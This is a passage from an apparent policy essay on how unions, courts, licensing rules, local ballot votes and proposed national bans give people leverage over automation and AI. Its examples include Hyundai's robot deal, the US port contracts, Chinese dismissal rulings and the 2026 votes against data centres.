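Control over the robot plan was probably the most expensive thing for Hyundai to concede, because its shares had risen to record highs on the plan and a union veto would have put it in doubt. A rise of 100,000 won a month for about 40,000 members costs only 48 billion won a year, before any effect on bonuses and overtime. Management therefore had good reason to offer money first, and most of those who voted accepted it.

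The labour ministry's September guidance against strikes over the introduction of robots has since made it harder for the union to try again.

### Is the settlement a first step?

In *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, 권 and 황 (2026) describe the deal as a compromise between the speed of automation and job security. They think it matters because it gives labor and management a framework for discussing how automation will change jobs.

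The union has arguably gained time and members before any Atlas reaches Korea. If Hyundai does share its plans, the union will know which tasks are at risk while its members still do them, which is when a strike over transfers or retraining would hurt Hyundai most. New recruits would add younger members with decades of work ahead. Hyundai also agreed to withdraw all ten of its damages claims and asset seizures against the union, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026), so the union can plan its next strike without facing those claims.

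The union may be able to use these gains fairly soon. Hyundai is about to rebuild one of its Korean plants and another production line, which will require moving many workers, as 홍 reports in *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의*. Hyundai also plans to bring its automated-factory technology to a new electric-car factory in Ulsan, according to the Miami Herald. The union can stop production at these sites, unlike in Georgia.

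The promise to talk was not entirely new. On 13 July, six weeks before the settlement, a Hyundai official said the two sides had already agreed to study and discuss the robots together. The August agreement adds a duty to share information, but management can still proceed despite objections.

The hiring promise is more concrete, but Hyundai could keep it, dismiss nobody and still employ far fewer people by 2030. The company will recruit 200 people in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028. If just 2 per cent of its roughly 40,000 union members retired each year, 1,600 would leave in two years, and the recruits would replace fewer than a third of them. The World Socialist Web Site says Hyundai has cut nearly 10,000 jobs over the past decade.

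### Do strong unions slow the adoption of robots?

Giorgio Presidente (2023), in *Institutions, Holdup, and Automation*, compared developing and advanced economies and found more investment in industrial robots where institutions favoured labour. This gives little reason to think that unions generally kept these earlier robots out. The relationship was strongest in industries where firms have to spend heavily on equipment whose cost they cannot recover. Once a company has built a car factory, for example, it cannot easily move the investment elsewhere, so workers can demand a larger share of the profit. Robots make the company less vulnerable to such demands, so workers' bargaining power can itself encourage automation.

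*Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) found a similar pattern inside firms. Among more than 20,000 European workplaces, those with employee representatives were more likely to use robots, and a history of strikes did not seem to explain the difference. Representatives may sometimes make new technology easier to introduce, for example by negotiating retraining. If so, Hyundai's promise of joint planning could speed up the arrival of Atlas in Korea.

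Both studies report correlations, and large, profitable firms may be more likely to have both unions and robots. *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022) shows that countries also adopt more robots when their workforces are ageing faster, because they run short of middle-aged people for manual production work. South Korea is ageing rapidly and has a powerful car workers' union. In 2023 it also had the most industrial robots per manufacturing worker in the world, about one for every ten workers, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

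A union that wins higher pay without a say over technology gives its employer more reason to automate. If the worker in the earlier example cost 110 million won a year instead of 100 million, Atlas would need to produce only 49 per cent of that worker's output to pay for itself, instead of 54 per cent.

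## Port contracts and Chinese court rulings on replacing workers

Hyundai's workers won only a promise of talks about robots. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf Coasts used the threat of stopping trade to win a contract that bans fully automated ports until 2030. Chinese workers had no such threat to make and relied on judges and officials. Courts there have ruled that an employer cannot dismiss people simply because AI now does their jobs.

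### The 1960 bargain on the West Coast

In the 1950s, dockworkers on the American West Coast moved most cargo piece by piece, under union rules that kept the number of jobs high. The rules limited how much a crane could lift in one sling, set the size of each work gang and required workers to handle some cargo more than once. If a lorry arrived with goods already stacked on a pallet, for example, dockworkers might take the goods off and stack them again.

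Their union, now called the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), gave up these rules in the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of October 1960. It let employers change working methods and use labour-saving devices as long as they respected safety rules, according to the text in ILWU Local 19's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement (M&M)* (1960). The union's leader, Harry Bridges, had concluded that small disputes over each machine would eventually lead to a showdown, as FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* explains.

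In return, employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and a guaranteed weekly income. The existing workforce also received guaranteed employment, according to Labor Arts, a labour history site. But only fully registered "A" men could claim the new benefits, and partly registered "B" men got work only when no "A" men were left to call, according to *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960*.

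Luckily for the union, trade with Asia grew so fast in the 1960s that registered men had plenty of work and hardly needed the income guarantee. Air Freight News argues that West Coast ports benefited from accepting machines while East Coast ports missed similar gains by resisting them, though the East Coast was also much further from Asia.

Shipping containers later eliminated far more dock work than the old rules could have preserved. In 1971 West Coast dockworkers began a strike that lasted more than four months, partly over who would pack and unpack containers. Dock employment shrank over the following decades even as the ports handled much more cargo. Because the agreement protected registered dockworkers, those who lost out were largely people the ports would otherwise have hired.

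Under the present contract, employers can still install robots, but ILWU members maintain and repair them, and registered workers who cannot find full-time work may qualify for a guaranteed weekly income (Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract* (2025)). In the 2023 talks, the union secured a set number of mechanics at automated terminals, but S&P Global reports that it had less success in offsetting its earlier concessions on automation.

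### A three-day strike on the East and Gulf Coasts

A different union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas. About 45,000 of them stopped work on 1 October 2024. They wanted a 77 per cent pay rise over six years, and the employers had offered nearly 50 per cent. The strike ended after three days with an agreement on about 62 per cent.

Estimates of the strike's daily cost to the American economy varied widely. JPMorgan analysts put it at $3.8 billion to $4.5 billion, while the Conference Board, a business research group, put it at about $540 million. Delayed containers can still be delivered, so any estimate depends heavily on how much trade analysts assume would recover after the strike.

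The strikers lost little pay. Three eight-hour shifts at the old top rate of $39 an hour were worth $936. The *Master Contract* with the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), raises that rate in steps to $63 by October 2029. An offer of a 50 per cent raise would have taken it to $58.50. The extra $4.50 an hour is worth $9,000 in a year of 2,000 hours.

The October deal settled pay but left automation unresolved, and extended the old contract to 15 January 2025. In December, President-elect Donald Trump publicly supported the union's position on automation. The two sides reached a full agreement in January, and nearly 99 per cent of voters approved it in February, according to Schuler (2025) in *East and Gulf Coast Ports Avoid Chaos*.

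New recruits did much worse than existing members. Someone who starts in October 2029 will earn $30 an hour, less than half the top rate, which normally takes four years to reach.

### What the port contract says about machines

The main ban allows "no fully-automated terminals developed and no fully-automated container handling equipment used" before the contract expires on 30 September 2030. It defines fully automated as "devoid of human interaction". This definition is narrow, because a terminal where one person supervised 20 machines would not count as fully automated. The rules on staffing and particular kinds of crane therefore matter as much as the ban.

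| Technology | Rule until 30 September 2030 |
|---|---|
| Fully automated terminals and container equipment | Banned |
| Remotely operated cranes that load and unload ships | Banned |
| New remotely operated cranes that stack containers in the yard | Allowed, with at least one operator per machine when serving ships and lorries at the same time |
| Other technology that affects jobs | Allowed once the two sides agree on staffing or complete a set procedure |
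| Minor technology that does not affect jobs or hours | Allowed sooner if both heads of a joint committee agree |

An employer that wants to introduce technology affecting jobs must notify the union before buying it. Local negotiators then have 120 days to agree on how to use it. If they can't agree, a committee with three members from each side has 30 days to settle the dispute, and another 30 days can pass before the dispute goes to an arbitrator. The arbitrator must rule within 30 days of the end of the hearing. The union can therefore delay permitted technology by about 210 days, plus the length of the hearing, but it cannot block it permanently.

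A company that breaks the rules has to pay $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is roughly the annual basic pay of 34 dockworkers at the current top rate of $54 an hour. A large terminal might find it cheaper to pay than to obey, but if it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may also withhold labour, which makes the penalty much more serious.

The ban on full automation predates the strike. The 2018 contract included it in nearly the same words, as FreightWaves reported at the time. The union's executive vice-president, Dennis Daggett, named earlier consultation as one of the gains in the new contract, according to Supply Chain Dive. Employers also gained more freedom to modernise ports, provided they hire workers when they do, according to Fortune (2025).

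Dockworkers also still collect money from an earlier wave of automation. For each ton of container cargo that ILA members did not pack or unpack, shipping companies normally pay $2 towards extra pay for dockworkers and $2.50 towards their healthcare, or $45 for a container with 10 tons of cargo. These payments are the same however many dockworkers move the container, so they continue even as machines take over more of the work. However, half the money for extra pay comes from a levy of $1 a ton that dates from 1960, and the dollar has since lost about nine-tenths of its value to inflation.

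### Why ports give workers leverage

A port needs deep water, large cranes and railway connections, so a shipping company cannot quickly build another one. The ILA also bargains with employers along the whole coast at once. If only Savannah's dockworkers went on strike, ships could go to Charleston, but a coast-wide strike would close both ports.

Dock labour also costs little compared with the value of the goods passing through a port. If moving a container takes two hours of dockworkers' time, a rise of $24 an hour adds $48 to the cost, or about 0.1 per cent of the value of a container holding $50,000 of goods. Customers would barely notice that increase, but would lose far more if the goods didn't arrive.

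Importers who expect a strike can still avoid it by shipping early, using ports in Canada or Mexico, sending urgent goods by air or switching coasts. Fear of disruption during the West Coast talks in 2022 helped make New York and New Jersey the country's busiest container port for a time. In 2024 many importers moved cargo to the West Coast instead. The West Coast contract expires in July 2028, more than two years before the East Coast one, so importers should again be able to switch coasts when either expires. If the two unions bargained at the same time, importers could lose that option, though the harm to the public would also give the government more reason to intervene.

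A dispute in November 2026 showed how much leverage a small group of workers can have. About 250 security guards at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, members of ILWU Local 26, threatened to strike after more than a year of talks. The guards make up about 2 per cent of the ILWU's workforce there, but they work at six terminals that handle about 85 per cent of Long Beach's cargo and 33 per cent of Los Angeles's, according to employers' figures in *More Than 110 Trade Groups Urge Deal* (Schuler, 2026). Thousands of dockworkers with separate contracts might have refused to cross the guards' picket lines.

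The employers announced a tentative deal on 21 November, subject to a vote by the guards (Coglianese 2026, *Southern California port employers, watchmen union reach tentative deal*). Replacing the guards with cameras and automatic gates would be easier than replacing crane operators, so most of the guards' leverage came from the other dockworkers' support. Samsung's phone workers had no similar support from the company's chip workers.

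The dockworkers also had an advantage over Hyundai's car workers, whose employer could test its robots in Georgia, beyond the Korean union's reach. A port company can test machines in Rotterdam, but it eventually has to install them at the American terminal where the union can stop work. The ban helps preserve this leverage, because dockworkers can close any terminal that still needs them in 2030.

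### Three Chinese workers who challenged their dismissal

Chinese court rulings have protected workers whose refusal to work would have done their employers little harm. In three prominent cases, the employer argued that AI had made the worker's job unnecessary, and the worker won.

| | Beijing | Hangzhou | Guangzhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | Liu, who collected map data | Zhou, who supervised checks on AI answers | Wei, a graphic designer |
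| What the employer did | Closed the department and dismissed Liu | Offered a job at 40% less pay, then dismissed Zhou | Abolished the job and offered only severance |
| Who ruled for the worker | An arbitration panel | Arbitrators and two courts | Two courts, after arbitrators had backed the employer |
| Reported award | 791,815 yuan (about $115,000) | Over 260,000 yuan ($38,000) | About 35,000 yuan ($5,000) more than the employer had paid |

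Liu had worked for the company since 2009, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The company switched to automated data collection in early 2024 and dismissed Liu at the end of that year. Beijing's labour bureau published the case in December 2025. The size of the award comes from a much weaker source, LeoDex's *Beijing rules AI automation cannot justify mass layoffs, orders compensation*, but the figure is plausible because it matches the legal formula for about fifteen and a half years' service at 25,500 yuan a month.

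Zhou joined a technology company in November 2022 and earned 25,000 yuan a month. When language models took over Zhou's checking work, the company offered Zhou a lower post at 15,000 yuan. Zhou refused, and the company ended the contract and offered 311,695 yuan, according to eHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026), on a city government site. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court published its decision against the company on 28 April 2026.

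*Chinese courts rule AI-driven layoffs and pay cuts illegal* (Wang, 2026) reports that the court ordered the company to pay more than 260,000 yuan. Neither account makes clear whether this was on top of the company's offer. If it replaced the offer, Zhou won the case but received less than the company had offered.

Wei's employer in Guangzhou had already paid about 33,000 yuan in severance and 8,000 in place of notice. It said an AI drawing system could do Wei's work, but had created a post for a designer who could handle whole projects. The company claimed to have discussed this job with Wei but could not prove it, according to Qianlong's *公司以“AI替岗”裁员，法官详解为何解雇违法* (2026). China Youth Daily's *公司以“AI替岗”为由裁员 劳动者被判获双倍赔偿* (2026) reports that Wei told the court the new job would have been acceptable.

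### The legal test and how far it reaches

All three employers relied on the same part of China's Labour Contract Law. It allows dismissal when a "major change in objective circumstances" makes a contract impossible to carry out and the two sides cannot agree on a new one.

The Beijing panel explained that such a change must be unforeseeable to both sides when they sign the contract. It must also prevent them from carrying out the main terms, or make doing so unfairly expensive. Examples include natural disasters and changes in the law that force a company to move or stop production. Introducing AI did not qualify because the company had chosen to do so to compete (Beijing Daily's *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇 北京仲裁案例明确:构成违法解除* (2025)).

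The courts left open the possibility that AI could justify some dismissals. Chen Shiyuan, the judge who handled Wei's appeal, said courts must consider whether AI's takeover of a particular job was irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control. An employer whose competitors had all automated could argue that it had no real choice. But anyone who signs a contract today can foresee that AI might do the job, so employers will find it hard to show that AI's takeover of a recent recruit's job was unforeseeable.

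Even then, the employer would first have to try to agree on a new contract. Chen also asked whether training or a transfer could have kept the worker employed. German law sets a similar condition but more readily allows automation as a reason for dismissal. According to Deutsche Welle (2026), an employer in Germany may dismiss someone whose job has permanently disappeared if the business decision was reasonable and no other suitable post exists.

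Chinese courts are not bound by each other's decisions in the way that American and British courts are, but Hangzhou published Zhou's case as a "typical" example, which encourages other judges to follow it. Zhou's lawyer, Jiang Xiaotong, said the designation had made people much more willing to sue, according to The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026). The outcome of Wei's case was far from certain, since arbitrators in Guangzhou initially sided with the employer.

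### What Chinese employers can still do

An employer can still introduce the AI. The employer can retrain the worker, offer another job on reasonable terms, negotiate a voluntary departure, or let some fixed-term contracts expire. It can also stop hiring, since workers can't challenge a dismissal if no one is dismissed.

An employer may even choose to break the rule and pay compensation. Standard severance is one month's pay for each year of service, and compensation for unlawful dismissal is double that. Workers can ask for their jobs back instead, but if they take the money, breaking the rule costs the employer only one extra month's pay per year of service. For someone who has worked for three years at 25,000 yuan a month, that is 75,000 yuan. An employer that saved the whole salary by using AI would recover this extra cost in three months. For someone with 15 years' service, it would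 take 15 months, so the rule protects long-serving staff best.

The same law sets a separate procedure for large redundancies. It lists major technological innovation among the grounds for dismissing at least 20 people, or a tenth of the workforce, if the employer still needs to cut jobs after trying to change contracts. The employer must also explain its plans to staff or their union, hear their views and report to the labour authorities. A company that follows these steps could therefore have a stronger legal case for replacing 20 people with AI than for replacing one.

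*His boss asked if AI could replace human coders* (Chan and Fu, 2026) describes a software engineer in Beijing who lost his job, along with 160 colleagues, two weeks after his boss asked this. The layoffs happened despite the court rulings, and *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI but employees remain anxious* (Pak, 2026) reports that workers still have a lot to worry about.

The Chinese government has its own reasons to protect workers. Youth unemployment was about 17 per cent in 2026, and more than 200 million people were in insecure gig work. But the government also wants companies to adopt AI quickly. Like the elites in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, it may make concessions to avoid unrest. If it later changes its mind, workers have no independent unions or competitive elections to help them defend those concessions.

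### Utah lets AI renew prescriptions

Licensing laws can protect human work without mentioning AI. A patient renewing a prescription usually needs approval from a doctor or another licensed professional, even if the patient's condition hasn't changed.

In January 2026, Utah announced a trial in which AI made by Doctronic can renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. A state office can temporarily relax rules for companies testing AI. The trial covers about 190 common medicines and excludes those with a high risk of abuse, such as opioid painkillers. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the AI can approve renewals in that class on its own. The AI refers uncertain cases to a doctor.

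The trial concerns one routine task, so doctors with more patients than they can see may welcome it. It also shows how a licensing rule can weaken without a dispute over pay. Doctors could strike, but a strike over a task that machines can do would draw attention to how patients might manage without them. Their better argument is about safety, but it will weaken if the AI makes few mistakes. Patients would save time and money, so doctors would also face public pressure to accept the change.

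Rules that require a human judge may last longer, because many people would object to a machine sentencing a defendant to prison even if its decisions were more consistent.

### Do these rules help workers or only delay change?

Port employers argue that restrictions on automation leave American ports behind those in Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore. Importers and exporters then pay more or wait longer, and some of that cost reaches customers who earn much less than an experienced dockworker. The rules also benefit people who already have jobs more than those trying to enter the trade, such as the "B" men of 1960 and the new recruits paid $30 an hour.

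Protection against dismissal can also discourage hiring. A Chinese employer that expects to replace a new recruit with AI and pay the additional compensation will owe an extra month's pay for each year worked, which adds about 8 per cent (1/12) to wages. If the employer puts the chance of replacement at 50 per cent, the expected cost is about 4 per cent of wages. This is fairly small, but it gives firms another reason to buy AI instead of training a junior employee. The gap in white-collar hiring suggests that young people already bear much of the burden of automation.

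The unions reply that cheaper ports mainly benefit shipping companies, many of them foreign. In a 2023 speech, the ILA's president, Harold Daggett, attacked the Danish company Maersk over automation and showed a video with the claim that machines had eliminated about 600 dockworkers' jobs in Los Angeles and Long Beach (S&P Global, 2023). The figure comes from a union and leaves out any jobs that faster ports might create elsewhere, though the dockworkers who lost their jobs are unlikely to get those new ones.

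The productivity argument is also weaker than employers suggest. The consulting firm McKinsey found in 2018 that automated ports had cut their operating costs by less than expected and that their productivity had fallen. Those results may not apply to newer AI, which should cope better with unexpected problems in a busy yard. If the machines improve, the ban will cost employers more each year, and they will be willing to pay more in 2030 to end it.

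The dockworkers could then agree to automation in exchange for money, as the West Coast union did in 1960. A dockworker who was 50 when the contract began will be 56 when it expires, and might value a generous retirement offer more than another ban. Younger members would need a lasting benefit, such as an inflation-indexed levy on automated cargo, and would have to secure it before the machines arrived.

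Chinese workers depend more on what the government does with the time. Ma Yide, a member of the national legislature, has proposed requiring companies to report the likely effect on employment before they replace workers with AI on a large scale. Liu Qingfeng, another member and the founder of a technology company, wants special insurance for people who lose their jobs to AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, said in May 2026 that it was working on "comprehensive legislation" for AI (Zhang, 2026, *Surge in AI-related court cases*). A national law could turn the courts' reasoning into a firm duty to retrain and reassign workers, or it could give employers a clear right to dismiss them, which the courts have so far refused to do.

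## Local votes on data centres and proposed national bans on advanced AI

Voters can stop a data centre even if nobody needs their work, because builders usually need permission from a local government that residents elect. Dockworkers, by contrast, can close a port because it can't run without them. On 3 November 2026, communities in ten American states voted on measures about data centres, and nearly all voted against the builders. Some members of Congress want to go further and ban the most advanced AI.

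### What a data centre needs before it can open

Besides scarce chips, a data centre needs electricity, a grid connection, workers and permission to build. Before connecting a large site, the utility company must check that its power plants and lines can handle the extra load, and it often has to build more. The site also needs transformers to lower the voltage to a level it can use. Manufacturers build the largest ones to order, and in recent years buyers have often waited more than two years for them.

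The site can open only when the slowest of these steps is finished. Suppose the chips take one year to arrive, the building takes two, the transformers take three and the grid connection takes five. If all four start together, the site opens after five years. Faster chip deliveries would not change that date, nor would a six-month pause on building permits, as long as the developer kept its place in the queue for power.

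In its November 2026 outlook, the International Energy Agency projects that the world's data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030. Enlit World reports that they used about 485 in 2025. AI accounts for roughly three quarters of the increase. According to Asianet Newsable's summary of the outlook, late grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging are limiting growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support.

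Even so, building continues very quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI also reports that the record size for a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Computing capacity can grow faster than electricity use because newer chips do more computing with the same power.

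Construction workers are in demand too. In July 2026 Solman and Buhre reported for the American broadcaster PBS that unions were seeing significant new demand for their members. The 32 per cent pay premium that Skillit found on data-centre sites also suggests high demand, although it covers construction workers in general and not just electricians. Schulz reports in *Data Centers Power Wisconsin Construction Boom Despite Public Backlash* (2026) that half of new non-farm jobs in Wisconsin came from construction. An electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so training cannot relieve a shortage quickly.

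Electricians could delay a data centre by striking, but unlike its opponents they have no interest in preventing it, because building workers have leverage only while someone is building. Garrik Harwick, who manages an electricians' union branch in Wisconsin, told PBS he would love to see a data centre bring industry back to Janesville. When Lansing, Michigan, paused new data centres for 182 days, a representative of the local plumbers' and pipefitters' union warned of damage to the economy, according to Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (2026).

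### The ballot measures of 3 November 2026

CNBC counted 41 local data centre measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Ohio had 21 and Illinois had seven. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. The measures differed greatly in strength (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026).

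| Type of measure | Where | Effect of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana, Ohio | No data centres |
| Ban above 25 megawatts | Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, Ohio | Small data centres remain legal |
| Public vote on large projects | Janesville, Wisconsin | Covers one site and plans above $450 million |
| Advisory question | Joliet, Illinois | Nearly 80% voted no, but the council can still say yes |
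| Extra review of industrial projects | Harwood, North Dakota | Voters rejected the extra review |

Across all the measures, 77 per cent of voters opposed data centres, and citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the initiatives, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). Mahoney overstates the result in saying that every community except Harwood either banned data centres or halted all the planned ones. Joliet's vote was advisory, and Janesville can still approve a data centre if its voters agree. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) gives the number of states as 13, perhaps because it includes votes held earlier in the year.

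In one of those earlier votes, held in June, 88 per cent of voters in Monterey Park, California, chose to ban data centres throughout the city. The ban lasts until voters reverse it, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

Many opponents worry about noise, water and electricity bills. Solman and Buhre report that PJM, the country's largest grid operator, expects demand from data centres to add more than $6 billion to consumers' costs over three years. PJM serves about 67 million people, so this is roughly $30 a person each year. Jael Holzman, who covers these disputes for the climate website Heatmap, told PBS that AI's effect on people's job prospects makes them especially angry about the projects. Americans have had no direct vote on automation, and some may be using votes on land use to oppose it.

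### How Janesville turned down an $8 billion project

General Motors employed about 7,000 people in Janesville in the 1970s and about 1,200 when it closed its factory there in April 2009, according to WPR's *Janesville plans to take ownership of GM Assembly Plant site*. The land has been empty since the plant was demolished, partly because cleaning it up would cost about $30 million. Over five years the city proposed the site for more than ten other projects, which would have created between 130 and 1,700 jobs. None got beyond an initial review, according to the City of Janesville's *Initial Data Center Insights*. The city therefore had poor alternatives when a data-centre developer arrived.

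In emails from the spring of 2025, the developer, Viridian Partners of Colorado, told the city that building a data centre depended on getting into the power queue early, according to the Wisconsin Newspaper Association's *City of Janesville defends data center discussions about GM plant site* (2026). In November 2025 the council voted to sign a letter of intent. If the two sides reached a final deal, Viridian would pay $10 million for the land and take responsibility for the clean-up, the city manager explained in an interview published by the City of Janesville.

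Viridian proposed 11 buildings with 800 megawatts of power, according to Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. For comparison, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the largest AI data centre then operating had 946 megawatts for its computers. The $8 billion project came with a promise of at least 13,000 construction jobs but only hundreds of permanent ones.

Residents objected to the risk of noise, light pollution, heavy water use and higher energy prices. In January 2026 the city clerk certified 3,927 signatures for a ballot measure. In the spring, voters elected two opponents of the project to the council, which promptly ended the agreement with Viridian. The Chamber of Commerce also withdrew its support.

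The November vote was meant to stop the council from reviving such a project on its own. Schulz (2026) reports in *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave* that the measure passed with 62.82 per cent of the vote. Each plan worth more than $450 million for the undeveloped parts of the site now needs majority support in its own public vote. Viridian said in July that it still hoped to revive the project.

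Janesville's residents had unusually strong control because the city owned the land. They had power over the decision but got no income from it, and they gave up $10 million, a free clean-up and years of property tax. Omanis, by contrast, got income from their oil without power over decisions. Business groups warned that investors would go to places that don't require a referendum. The $450 million threshold exempts most factories and housing schemes, but a company planning a larger project on the site would risk losing a referendum.

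### What developers offered other towns

DeForest, a Wisconsin village of 12,000 people, had negotiated much better terms for a $12 billion project by QTS Data Centers. *Why Madison Suburb of DeForest Shot Down $12 Billion Data Center Project* (Kertscher, 2026) describes a draft agreement with more than a dozen requirements. QTS would have guaranteed $1.2 billion of taxable property, worth about $12 million a year to the village, its schools and other public bodies. It would also have paid tens of millions of dollars towards a local river, affordable housing and other needs. The agreement also included protections for electricity customers and nearby property owners.

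The tax guarantee was worth about $1,000 a year for each resident. It was only 0.1 per cent of the project's cost, so QTS could probably have afforded more. But the village dropped the project in January 2026, three weeks after announcing the agreement. Residents were angry that staff had met QTS seven months before telling the public, and some objected to any data centre.

This makes bargaining with a town harder than bargaining with a union. Samsung's union leaders could sign a deal and recommend it to members who wanted more money, but DeForest's officials could not count on residents to accept any terms, even good ones. A referendum requirement might improve later offers, since officials could truthfully tell a developer that voters would reject a poor one, but it might also deter the developer from making an offer. In Columbia County, Wisconsin, a company abandoned a $10 billion proposal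 after the town chair insisted on a public process, as Kertscher reports in *$10 Billion Data Center Proposal in Central Wisconsin Dropped* (2026).

Some developers have responded by offering smaller projects. Three weeks after the November votes, Johnson Creek, a village in the county next to Janesville's, was considering a data centre that its developer said would use far less power and water than the largest sites (Schulz (2026), *Johnson Creek Weighs Smaller Data Center In Era Of Big Backlash*).

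Other votes have come too late to stop a project. In April about two thirds of voters in Port Washington, also in Wisconsin, gave residents more control over incentives for developers, but a $15 billion campus for the software company Oracle was already under construction there.

### When local vetoes add up

A town's veto gives it little bargaining power if the developer has another good site. Suppose a project is worth 100 to a developer in one town and 90 at the next-best site, and the town gets nothing if the project goes elsewhere. In the earlier bargaining model, the surplus from agreement is 10, and an equal split gives the town 5. If voters elsewhere ban data centres and the best remaining alternative is worth 60, the surplus rises to 40 and the town gets 20. Bans therefore most benefit other towns that are still willing to host a data centre.

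Alternative sites are often close by. Microsoft dropped its plan for a data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents organised against it, but it has a very large site in neighbouring Mount Pleasant. By June 2026, officials were considering another data centre in the same county as Janesville (Bence, 2026, *Citizens push back on possible data center in Town of Beloit*).

One site is also small compared with the global figures. Three quarters of the increase that the International Energy Agency projects by 2030 is about 386 terawatt-hours a year, enough to run 55 campuses of 800 megawatts continuously. Blocking the Janesville campus therefore removed less than 2 per cent of the expected growth.

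But opponents have blocked or delayed many more projects. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted at least 75 in the United States in the first three months of 2026, together worth $130 billion, according to a report cited by Solman and Buhre. If they cost as much per megawatt as Janesville's, they would have had about 13,000 megawatts, nearly 30 per cent of the projected worldwide growth in AI's demand for power.

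The real effect is probably much smaller. Some of those projects are only delayed, and others might never have found enough electricity. Where power is the bottleneck, the first vetoes mostly change who gets to build. Suppose a region's grid can support another 1,000 megawatts and developers have proposed 3,000. If voters block 1,000, the remaining developers still use all the available power, and the region gets just as much compute. Total capacity falls only if voters block more than 2,000.

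Fast growth also makes up for lost sites quickly. If vetoes permanently removed half of all new capacity but the rest kept doubling every nine months, the industry would reach any given level of additions only nine months later. Vetoes would do more damage if they lowered the growth rate, which could happen if each year's larger projects had fewer and fewer sites available. If annual growth in new capacity slowed from 2.5-fold to twofold, the amount added in the fifth year would be a third of what it would have been.

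### From town councils to state governments

A state government can block new data centres at far more sites than a town can. In the spring, at least 11 states were considering pauses on new data centres, according to Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026). Ruddock reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have both called for a pause. In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa urged her opponent to stop construction until the legislature could pass restrictions. Texas and Georgia matter more than most states because developers are building so much there.

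In Georgia, Democrats won control of the Public Service Commission for the first time since 1996, after a campaign in which electricity bills were a major issue. The commission regulates the state's main power company, so it can influence how much households pay for power plants that serve data centres. Few towns could get those charges reduced by themselves.

State legislatures can also work against local voters, because they can usually override local planning rules. A state that wanted the tax revenue could allow data centres in towns that had banned them. For now, that would be unpopular. A Bowling Green State University poll cited by Trapnell found that 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

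Support for restrictions also persisted despite heavy spending by the industry. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, belongs to a network that spent millions on the 2026 elections. Ruddock says the spending achieved little. But voters had many other concerns, and we can't tell from a nationwide result what would have happened without the money.

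### Proposed national bans

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover much more than superintelligence.

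Reason also reports that in November Casar called a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress. It would cover recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. This is part of the loop that can make growth explode in Jones and Tonetti's model. Under the ban, companies could still use existing AI to replace workers, so it would mainly give people more time before AI could do the rest of their work.

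The narrower ban would be hard to define because developers already use AI to write code and run experiments, and lawmakers would have to specify when that help becomes self-improvement. Inspectors would also need to see what happens inside the companies, whereas data centre construction is visible from outside.

Public opinion gives the sponsors some support. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. But people who think it is too fast can still oppose a law that takes away a tool they use.

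Both bans would also be hard to get through Congress. Donald Trump has promised to use every tool available to help the United States build the world's most powerful AI infrastructure, and has ordered faster environmental reviews. If he vetoed a ban, supporters would need two-thirds majorities in both the House and the Senate to override him. The bills might still give their sponsors leverage, because AI companies that fear a ban may accept weaker rules to avoid one.

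A federal ban would close off every American site, but companies could still try to build abroad. They would have fewer alternatives than a developer leaving Janesville, since few countries have enough chips and spare electricity. But foreign competitors would gain time to catch up, which is one of the strongest arguments against an American pause without an international agreement.

### Voting when nobody needs your work

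A vote counts the same whether the voter is an engineer, a pensioner or unemployed. Many retired people no longer produce anything for sale, yet politicians in most democracies are reluctant to cut their pensions. Unlike strikers, voters don't lose wages, so their threats can be more credible than a threat to strike, although a town that rejects a data centre may give up tax revenue.

In Restrepo's economy, votes could give people more leverage than their work does. In the earlier example where compute produced 990 and labour 10, the owners of compute lost nothing in a general strike. They would lose 99 if a law shut down a tenth of the compute, so they would have good reason to offer concessions to prevent such a law, even if they had no use for anyone's labour.

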